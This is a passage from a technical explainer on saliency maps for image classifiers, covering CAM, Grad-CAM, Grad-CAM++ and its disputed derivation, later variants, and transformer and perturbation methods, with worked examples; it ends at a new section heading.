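# Grad-CAM++ and real-time saliency for image classifiers: how the maps are made and what they show

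## What a saliency map is, and the methods that came first

A saliency map is an array of numbers laid over an image, with higher values where a method estimates that the image matters more for a given class. Researchers compute these maps for image classifiers because a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still respond to the wrong thing. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier trained on that dataset could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow instead of the bear. Snow would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people mean by the class. One way to check whether a classifier uses this shortcut is to run it on pictures of bears without snow and of snow without bears. A saliency map is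 supposed to show this from a single ordinary picture of a bear in the snow.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a real classifier with the same fault as the hypothetical example. They trained it on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

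Two methods from 2017, both developed from earlier ones, represent the two main ways of making a saliency map. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) computes the map from derivatives inside the classifier, while Dabkowski and Gal (2017) train a second network to mask the image.

### Scores, feature maps and gradients

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The k-th feature map is usually written $A^k$. After most layers, the network applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Filters in early layers respond to small patterns, and those in later layers respond to larger ones, such as parts of objects. The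 grids are smaller in later layers, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels may end up as several hundred feature maps of 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells.

The final layers turn these feature maps into one number per class, the class score $S^c$. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p^c = \frac{\exp(S^c)}{\sum_j \exp(S^j)}$$

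Scores of 5, 3 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The probability of a class can therefore rise because its own score went up or because the other scores went down.

The forward pass computes the scores from the image. The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel, or to one cell of a feature map, is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. A backward pass works from the score back towards the image and computes all of these gradients together. Training a network requires the same computation, so every deep learning library already provides it, and a map built from gradients needs almost no extra work.

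### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the most direct route. They began with a linear classifier, $S^c(I) = w \cdot I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel of the image $I$ matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at that image. The map takes the size of the derivative at each pixel, choosing the largest over the colour channels:

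$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{channel}} \left| \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial I_{ij,\,\text{channel}}} \right|$$

High values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. These pixels often lie on the object, as Simonyan and his co-authors expected, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, which differs from how much that pixel contributes to the current score. Because the formula uses absolute values, a pixel that counts against the class appears as bright as one that counts equally for it.

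*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) produced much sharper pictures with guided backpropagation. This method changes the backward pass by setting the signal to zero at each ReLU wherever the ReLU's forward-pass input or the incoming gradient is negative. The result is no longer a true gradient, and for an image of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same.

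### Class activation mapping

Pixel gradients are detailed but noisy. The later feature maps capture larger patterns and still record where each one occurred, so they are a natural source for a cleaner map. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed that for one kind of network, the map can be derived from the score with simple algebra. They called the method class activation mapping (CAM).

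In this kind of network a step called global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer. It reduces each feature map to a single number, the average over its $Z$ cells. The class score is then a weighted sum of those averages, with one learned weight $w_k^c$ for each pair of feature map and class:

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Both operations are sums, so their order can change:

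$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The inner part, $L^c$, is the map. It applies to each cell the same weights that the network applies to the averages. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum without the $1/Z$, which only rescales the map.)

Suppose the grid has four cells and the network has two feature maps, one for bear ears and one for snow. The ear map has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere. The snow map has a 3 in each of the two bottom cells and zeros elsewhere. The weights for "polar bear" are 0.5 for ears and 1 for snow. The CAM is then 2 in the top left, 0 in the top right and 3 in each bottom cell. The average of those four values is 2, which is the class score, and three quarters of it comes from the snow map.

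So CAM divides the whole score among the cells, except for a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. This is a strong property that few later methods have, but it applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to pixels. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image places each cell over one square of the image, although the cell's value depends on a considerably wider patch.

The maps change with the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

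CAM's drawback is that it requires a particular architecture. Popular networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so CAM could not swap the order of the sums. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and retrained the networks. They describe the usual loss of accuracy as 1 to 2%. On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the top-guess error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of its loss. Another drawback is that the map explains the retrained network, which doesn't help someone who wanted to understand the original one.

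### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by getting the weights from gradients. In place of the learned weight $w_k^c$ they use the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature map, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

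The procedure takes one forward pass, a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, a weighted sum, a ReLU, and an enlargement to image size by bilinear interpolation, which blends between neighbouring cells. It works with any differentiable layers between the feature maps and the score, and doesn't require altering or retraining the network. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it on outputs other than class scores, making maps for the words of image captions and for answers to questions about pictures.

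In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. The derivative of $S^c$ with respect to each cell of $A^k$ is $w_k^c / Z$, so the average is also $w_k^c / Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM a generalisation of CAM.

The generalisation makes Grad-CAM an approximation of what CAM computes exactly, and the quality of the approximation depends on the network. In a network with fully connected layers, the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation. For example, if the score rises with a feature map's value in one cell and falls equally fast with its value in another, the average is zero and the feature map contributes nothing to the saliency map, although the score depends on both cells. The cells of the saliency map also no longer add up to the score. Grad-CAM++ replaces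 the plain average with a weighted one.

The ReLU, a separate choice, removes the map's negative cells, which Selvaraju and colleagues argue probably belong to other classes in the image. They tested this by drawing boxes around the highlighted regions and comparing them with boxes drawn by people. Without the ReLU, the error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps the map highlight the object, but weaker evidence that it helps explain the score, because regions that lower the score also contribute to it and the ReLU removes them. Using absolute values of the gradients reduced the error slightly further, to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues still kept the signed version because the maps with absolute values looked a bit worse, and because most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly checks whether a map can tell classes apart.

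Grad-CAM maps are blurry because they are computed on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer and then enlarged to the size of the image. For a 224 × 224 image, this layer has 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16, so each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. In ResNet-50 it has 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to 32 × 32 pixels. Interpolation smooths the enlarged map but adds no information, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the low resolution is why their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the earlier the layer, the less well its map follows the object. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation.

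One more choice hides in the formula, namely that it differentiates the score and not the softmax probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) works out what the alternative would do. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \,(L^c - L^k)$$

where $L^c$ and $L^k$ are the maps for the scores. The map for the probability thus subtracts whatever supports the rival classes, and it comes closer to answering "why this class and not another?". It also shrinks as the classifier becomes certain. At a probability of 0.99, the weights $p^k$ of all the rivals together come to only 0.01. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prefer the probability for gradient methods in general but make an exception for Grad-CAM, on account of these vanishing gradients. Most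 CAM-type methods use the score.

Many more CAM methods have since appeared. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers and finds that the methods share a common form, a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a ReLU or a similar function. They differ mainly in how they set the weights and which layer they use. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, have no convolutional feature maps. They divide the image into patches and exchange information between all of them, so CAM-type methods for transformers have to rebuild the map from the patches.

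### Changing the image instead

Simonyan's pixel maps and Grad-CAM are gradient-based, meaning they build the map from derivatives of the class score inside the classifier. CAM uses the learned output weights instead of derivatives, but in the networks it applies to, those weights match the gradients up to a constant factor. Perturbation-based methods change the image and measure how the output changes. In an early version, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered parts of the image and recorded the classifier's response. The two approaches can disagree even when both work as intended, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and a perturbation the effect of a large one. Suppose a score rises with the amount of visible fur up to some level and then stays flat. In a picture with plenty of fur, the derivative is zero, yet removing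 all the fur would make the score collapse. The large change is more relevant to the snow question. Perturbation also needs no access to the inside of the classifier, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, whereas a gradient method needs a differentiable network and access to its internals. But perturbation can be slow, and the edit itself can affect the result. Dabkowski and Gal report that the usual search for a salient region takes hundreds of iterations per image, which is why they train a network to produce the mask in one pass. They also note that an image with a region removed is unlike anything in the training data, and that if the gap is filled with green, the classifier may treat it as evidence of grass.

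### Localisation, faithfulness and usefulness

People may mean different things when they call a saliency map good. Localisation is how well the map matches the region people have outlined as the object. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Usefulness is whether the map helps a person do better at a task, such as spotting a bad classifier.

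If the polar bear classifier relies on snow, a map that correctly marks the snow will fail every localisation test, while one that outlines the bear will pass and may wrongly persuade a reader that the classifier is sound. Localisation is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier uses the object, which is what the map was meant to reveal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly criticise earlier researchers for judging maps mainly by human ratings and overlap with bounding boxes, neither of which necessarily reflects the factors behind the network's decision.

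Selvaraju and colleagues tested the three properties separately. For faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how the score changed, and compared those changes with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did best of the existing methods they compared, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, although they could fairly call its localisation results strong.

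To test whether explanations are useful, researchers need to know what people conclude without them, as the wolf and husky experiment shows. Ribeiro and his co-authors first showed people ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". More than a third of the people trusted the classifier, but a little less than half already guessed, among other things, that it might be using snow. Trust fell substantially after they saw the explanations, though Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that the sample was small.

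## How Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps, and whether its derivation holds

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the gradient of the class score averaged over all its cells. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this average depends on how much of the image a pattern covers. Suppose the gradient is high only in the cells where a pattern occurs, and equally high for every pattern. A pattern that fills a fifth of the grid then gets a much larger weight than one that fills two cells, so the smaller pattern fades from the saliency map.

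The Grad-CAM++ paper attributes two visible faults in Grad-CAM to the fading of feature maps that cover fewer cells. First, Grad-CAM can miss one of several objects of the same class. Two dogs seen from the same side excite much the same feature maps, but a dog facing the camera and a dog in profile may excite different ones, and Grad-CAM can miss the dog whose maps cover fewer cells. Second, Grad-CAM can mark only part of a single object, because the parts of an object also excite different feature maps. In one of the paper's example pictures, Grad-CAM marks only part of a snake, while Grad-CAM++ marks the whole body.

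### A toy case with three feature maps

The argument for Grad-CAM++ starts from a hypothetical classifier that only decides whether an object is present. The classifier has three feature maps of 80 cells each. A cell is 1 if the map's pattern occurs there and 0 otherwise. The maps have 15, 4 and 2 cells equal to 1, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 everywhere else.

Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, a ratio of 7.5 : 2 : 1. The part of the object that the third map detects is less than a seventh as bright as the part the first map detects, although the gradient is 1 in both places.

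Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted sum, which has a coefficient $\alpha$ for every cell of every feature map:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

$Y^c$ is a smooth function of the class score $S^c$. The ReLU sets negative gradients to zero, so a cell counts towards the weight only if raising its value would raise the score. For the toy case, the Grad-CAM++ paper chooses the coefficients by hand. In each active cell, $\alpha$ is one divided by the sum of that map's gradients, or 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 for the three maps. All three weights are then 1, and every part of the object is equally bright.

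The Grad-CAM++ paper introduces its toy gradients "without loss of generality", but they don't represent every network. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, active or not, so Grad-CAM's weight doesn't depend on the size of the pattern. Small patterns fade only in networks where the gradient varies within a map. It does in VGG-16, the network used in the paper's main experiments, because of the fully connected layers. Global average pooling may even cause the opposite problem. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Bae, Noh and Kim argued in 2020 that it can give too much emphasis to feature maps with small active areas.

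### Deriving the coefficients

A real classifier needs a general rule for $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for one in the equation behind CAM, in which the score is the sum of the feature maps' totals, each multiplied by its weight. They put their own weights into it:

$$Y^c = \sum_k \left[\sum_{a,b} \alpha_{ab}^{kc} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\right] \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

They leave out the ReLU at this stage, on the grounds that it only acts as a threshold. Next they differentiate both sides with respect to one cell, $A^k_{ij}$. The product rule gives two terms, one from the map's total and one from the bracket:

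$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_{ab}^{kc} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + \left(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\right) \alpha_{ij}^{kc} \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}$$

This still contains the coefficients of all the map's other cells. Differentiating once more with respect to the same cell removes them:

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\alpha_{ij}^{kc} \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \left(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\right) \alpha_{ij}^{kc} \frac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}$$

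Only one coefficient is left, and it can be isolated:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \left(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\right) \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

The raw class score is no use in this formula. Linear layers and ReLUs make it a piecewise linear function of the feature maps, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore pass the score through an exponential, $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$. If $g$ stands for the gradient $\partial S^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the first three derivatives of $Y^c$ are $e^{S^c} g$, $e^{S^c} g^2$ and $e^{S^c} g^3$. The exponential cancels:

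$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3 \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

The shorter form on the right holds wherever $g$ is not zero. Where it is zero, implementations set $\alpha$ to zero.

The final formula needs only the gradients that Grad-CAM already computes, so one backward pass is enough. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. Other smooth functions could replace the exponential. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also derive the coefficients for softmax, where the formulas are longer and involve the gradients of every class's score.

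From the classifier, the Grad-CAM++ formula uses only the feature maps and the first derivatives of the class score with respect to them. The derivation also involves higher-order derivatives, but these come entirely from the exponential function, which is the same for every network and image. The documentation of the Python library grad-cam says the method uses second-order gradients, and Eshghi and colleagues list its mechanism as "positive higher-order partial derivatives". Both descriptions fit the derivation better than the final formula.

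### The toy case in the finished formula

Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not apply their final formula to the toy case. For a map with $n$ active cells, each with value 1 and gradient $g$, the formula gives a weight of $ng/(2 + ng)$ times $e^{S^c}$, a factor all the maps share. The ratios in the last two rows below come from this expression.

| Rule | Weights for 15, 4 and 2 active cells | Ratio |
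|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15/80, 4/80, 2/80 | 7.5 : 2 : 1 |
| Coefficients chosen by hand | 1, 1, 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| Final formula, $g = 1$ | 15/17, 4/6, 2/4 | about 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 |
| Final formula, $g = 0.01$ | 0.070, 0.020, 0.010 | about 7 : 2 : 1 |

With a gradient of 1, the formula makes the weights much closer to equal than Grad-CAM does, but with a gradient of 0.01 it hardly changes Grad-CAM's ratio. The difference comes from the 2 in the denominator. The weight is close to 1 whatever the number of cells when $ng$ is much larger than 2, but when $ng$ is much smaller than 2, the weight is about $ng/2$ and grows in proportion to the number of cells, as it does in Grad-CAM.

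The quantity $ng$ is roughly what one feature map contributes to the class score. The formula therefore helps small patterns only if individual feature maps contribute several units each, which is unlikely in a large network. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps. If they contributed equally to a score of 20, each would add about 0.04, and the coefficients would all be close to 1/2.

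### Problems in the derivation

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, find that the derivation doesn't determine the coefficients. It starts from one equation per class, while VGG-16 has a coefficient for each of 14 × 14 cells in 512 feature maps, about 100,000 in all. Almost any set of coefficients satisfies the equation once they are all multiplied by the same factor. Equal coefficients satisfy it too, so the equation doesn't justify choosing a weighted average over a plain one.

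The derivation gets a unique answer from this equation only by treating the coefficients as constants while differentiating, but the final formula makes them depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare the step to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ for $\alpha$. The answer is $\alpha = x$, but differentiating both sides as if $\alpha$ were constant gives $\alpha = 2x$.

Even with constant coefficients, the derivative on the right-hand side is wrong. Every gradient in the bracket depends on every cell of every feature map, so the correct derivative sums over all the feature maps and includes mixed derivatives with respect to two different cells. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep only the terms in which both cells are the same, and mention this only as a reason the method is fast. With the exponential, the omitted mixed derivative for two cells with gradients $g$ and $h$ is $e^{S^c} g h$, which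 is as large as the terms they keep.

Lerma and Lucas also observe that the resulting coefficients may not satisfy the equation they were derived from. Adding a linear function of the feature maps to $Y^c$ changes the equation but not the second and third derivatives of $Y^c$, so the coefficients stay the same.

The derivation fails in the earlier example of a network with four cells, one feature map for bear ears and one for snow, whose score for "polar bear" is 2. The Grad-CAM++ formula gives weights of about 0.20 for ears and 0.29 for snow, again without the shared factor $e^{S^c}$. Putting these weights back into the starting equation gives about 2.5 times the correct value of $Y^c$. CAM, which is exact for this network, assigns 2 to the ear cell and 3 to each snow cell. Grad-CAM++ assigns 0.80 and 0.86, so the ear looks almost as bright as the snow. This makes the network's reliance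 on snow harder to see than in CAM's map. The distortion would be milder in a network with hundreds of feature maps, because each map contributes less to the score.

The exponential is a further arbitrary choice. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$, and that it leads to different coefficients:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda g \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

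In the toy case with a gradient of 0.01, setting $\lambda$ to 100 gives the same ratio as a gradient of 1. Whether Grad-CAM++ recovers the small patterns therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the derivation does not fix.

### What the coefficients look like in a real network

Lerma and Lucas also measured the coefficients, since a formula with a faulty derivation can still work well. They ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a later test set with the same classes as ImageNet. In one sample image, the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding zeros and outliers. Across the whole set, they also clustered around 1/2.

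If every coefficient is 1/2, the weight of a feature map is half the sum of its positive gradients. The factor of a half disappears when the finished map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas call the method that remains Grad-CAM+:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Grad-CAM+ is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. Some existing software implements it under the name "Grad-CAM", so two published results for "Grad-CAM" may come from different methods. With its ReLU on the gradients, Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM+ when every coefficient is $1/Z$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that it reduces to Grad-CAM in this case, and therefore call it a loose generalisation of Grad-CAM.

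Some coefficients are far from 1/2. When $g \sum A$ is close to −2, the denominator approaches zero and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. The coefficients ranged from −83.78 to 42.94 in the single image, and from about −1.4 million to 559,000 over the whole set. Lerma and Lucas conclude that the computation is numerically unstable and see no reason to give a cell so much weight.

This instability does less harm to the published method than one might expect from the size of the coefficients. If the feature maps are taken after a ReLU, as they usually are, their totals can't be negative, so $g \sum A$ can be close to −2 only where $g$ is negative. The ReLU in the weight formula sets those gradients to zero, so the huge coefficients are multiplied by zero. Where $g$ is positive, the coefficient lies between 0 and 1/2.

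### Where the improvement comes from

Grad-CAM++ changes the coefficients that Grad-CAM applies to the gradients, and it removes negative gradients. Neither paper tested all four combinations of these changes, but the two papers together did.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed the ReLU from the gradients and kept the coefficients. They tested this on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects, and measured Average Drop, the mean percentage of confidence lost when the classifier is given only the highlighted image. Lerma and Lucas tested the opposite combination, removing the coefficients and keeping the ReLU, so that only positive gradients counted. They used 4,219 of the 10,000 images, those for which the classifier, VGG-16, gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its map, gave the result to VGG-16 and recorded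 the probability of the correct class. To compare two methods, they divided one method's probability by the other's for each image and took the geometric mean of these ratios.

| Method | Coefficients | Gradients | Average Drop, VOC 2007 (lower is better) | Probability relative to Grad-CAM, ImageNetV2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | equal | all | 28.54 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | equal | positive only | not tested | 1.16 / 1.25 |
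| Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU on gradients | $\alpha$ | all | 32.43 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\alpha$ | positive only | 19.53 | 1.24 / 1.27 |

The first number in the last column is for maps built from gradients of the class score, and the second is for maps built from gradients of the softmax probability. Grad-CAM++ reached 1.06 and 1.01 when compared directly with Grad-CAM+.

Without the ReLU, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on about 74% of the images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this as proof that positive gradients are critical. Lerma and Lucas cite it to support their view that removing negative gradients produces the improvement over Grad-CAM and the coefficients add little.

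The experiment is a weaker test of negative gradients than either paper assumes, because its poor result may be due as much to unstable coefficients. If the coefficients had stayed close to 1/2, the altered method would have reproduced Grad-CAM's maps and scored the same, but it scored clearly worse. One possible reason is that removing the ReLU brought back the negative gradients along with the huge coefficients attached to some of them. A negative coefficient even turns a negative gradient into a positive contribution.

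The comparison between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+ doesn't have this problem, because they differ only in how they treat negative gradients. On a logarithmic scale, where successive ratios add up, removing negative gradients accounts for about 70% of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM when both use score gradients, and about 90% when both use probability gradients.

The word "equivalent" in Lerma and Lucas's title is thus more accurate for probability gradients than for score gradients, which are the usual choice. The ratio between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ also varied less between images with probability gradients. The standard deviation of its logarithm was 0.11, a factor of about 1.1 in either direction, compared with 0.41, a factor of about 1.5, with score gradients. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the coefficients get closer to 1/2 as the gradients shrink, and probability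 gradients shrink when the classifier is confident.

Another group's results conflict with the claim that Grad-CAM++ is nearly equivalent to Grad-CAM+, which is Grad-CAM with only the positive gradients kept. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and used saliency maps to outline the objects. They scored the outlines by mean IoU, the area shared with the correct region divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM scored 25.31%, Grad-CAM+ scored 26.23%, and Grad-CAM++ scored 20.32%. Grad-CAM++ also found only 27% of the object pixels, against 44% for Grad-CAM+, even though it was designed to cover objects more completely.

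Dong and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their implementation of Grad-CAM++ may differ from the one that Lerma and Lucas used, or the coefficients may be further from 1/2 in a classifier trained on 20 classes. Lerma and Lucas tested only one network on one dataset. Their explanation is convincing for VGG-16 on ImageNet-like photographs, but unsettled for other networks and other kinds of images.

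Removing negative gradients tends to produce fuller maps, which look better on a large object, but some of the added brightness can fall where the evidence is negative. Suppose a feature map has a value of 1 in two cells, with a gradient of +1 in the first and −3 in the second. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of −1 and darkens both cells, including the one that supports the class. Grad-CAM+ sets the −3 to zero, gives the map a weight of 0.5 and brightens both cells, including the one that counts against the class. The same trade-off arises in any method that gives a whole feature map a single weight.

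### Successors: more gradients, and a weight for each position

LayerCAM avoids the choice by giving each cell its own weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer maps than the last convolutional layer can provide, mainly for locating and outlining objects when the training data contain only image labels. The method multiplies each cell by its own gradient, if that gradient is positive, and adds up the results over the feature maps:

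$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

In the example with gradients of +1 and −3, LayerCAM assigns 1 to the first cell and 0 to the second. In the toy case with 15, 4 and 2 active cells, it makes all the active cells equally bright, regardless of gradient size. It therefore achieves what Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted from their coefficients without using any. HiResCAM, a related method, also multiplies each cell's activation by its gradient but keeps the negative gradients.

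Weighting each position separately also makes earlier layers more usable. Dong and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the five stages of VGG-16 and got a mean IoU of 25.31% at the last stage, 14.03% at the one before and 10.13% at the first. Adding the maps from all five stages gave 21.57%, worse than the last stage alone. LayerCAM scored 26.14% at the last stage and 30.83% with all five.

Most of that advantage comes from combining the stages, since LayerCAM and Grad-CAM+ perform almost equally at the last stage alone. Dong and colleagues also dispute the claim that combining layers works only for LayerCAM. Once they dropped the negative gradients and the smallest fifth of the positive ones, Grad-CAM with all five stages reached 28.34%. On photographs of industrial surface defects, the same method reached 35.37%, ahead of LayerCAM's 28.92%, though all these figures measure only localisation.

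Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, kept a single weight for each feature map and tried to make the gradients steadier. They borrowed the idea from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image. Smooth Grad-CAM++ makes copies of the image with random noise added, averages the first, second and third derivatives over them, and puts the averages into the Grad-CAM++ formula. The averaging comes before the ReLU, so a gradient counts only if its average over the copies is positive. The computation grows with the number of copies, which was five in the published examples. The method can also draw maps for selected feature maps or single cells.

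The printed formula for the smoothed coefficients, probably by mistake, has a first derivative in the numerator where Grad-CAM++ has a second derivative. Omeiza and colleagues report maps that are sharper and cover more of the object, such as the legs of a water bird. They present only a handful of pictures and no scores, which isn't enough to show whether smoothing makes the maps more faithful. If the coefficients are nearly constant, smoothing must act mainly by changing which gradients count as positive and how large they are.

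Other successors in the review by Eshghi and colleagues change the gradient signal itself. Integrated Grad-CAM adds up gradients along a path of images, because the gradient at a single image can be close to zero even for a feature that matters. Relevance-CAM replaces gradients with relevance scores, which a set of rules passes back through the network layer by layer, and is more reliable in the earlier layers. Finer-CAM keeps the weighting but explains the difference between the scores of the class and a similar class, since an ordinary map for one bird species also marks the features it shares with related species. The resulting map depends on which similar class the user picks.

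### Carrying the maps over to vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. The same entry from every token can be arranged in this grid to serve as a feature map, and the Grad-CAM formula then works as before.

The Grad-CAM++ formula can run on a grid of transformer tokens, but the reasoning behind its short form doesn't apply there. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumed that only linear layers and ReLUs follow the feature maps. Transformers use curved functions, including a softmax in every attention layer, so the second derivative of the score is no longer zero. Token entries can also be negative, so the denominator can approach zero where the gradient is positive, and the ReLU then doesn't remove the extreme coefficients.

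In each layer, attention weights set how much information each token takes from the others, and a separate class token gathers the information for the final decision. Researchers have mapped the attention weights of one layer, or multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers, a procedure called attention rollout. Eshghi and colleagues warn against reading either as an explanation. A patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the class, and rollout assumes that information flows linearly through a network that also transforms it nonlinearly.

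The review describes a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that passes relevance backwards from the class score to the patches. It assigns relevance locally in each layer and tracks it through the attention and the skip connections, which carry a token past a layer unchanged. The rules are designed to keep the total relevance constant. In tests on images and text, the method outperformed maps based on attention alone. It needs access to the model's internals and rules for each component, so it is harder to apply to a new architecture than Grad-CAM.

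Other methods build the map into the transformer. MCTformer has several class tokens instead of one, so the attention from each class token to the patches forms a map for that class. Prompt-CAM adds learned inputs for each class to a pretrained transformer and takes the map from the attention from those inputs to the patches. Both are designed largely for localisation. Like CAM applied to VGG, they explain a modified network rather than the original.

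## Finding the region by changing the image

For some classifiers, a gradient map depends little on the image. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) gives the example of a linear classifier, where the gradient at each pixel is that pixel's weight, so every image gets the same map. Deleting a pixel by setting it to zero changes the score by the weight times the pixel's value, which does depend on the image. Perturbation-based methods rely on such deletions, but they differ in how they choose what to delete and in what they put in its place.

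### A sliding patch and two seals

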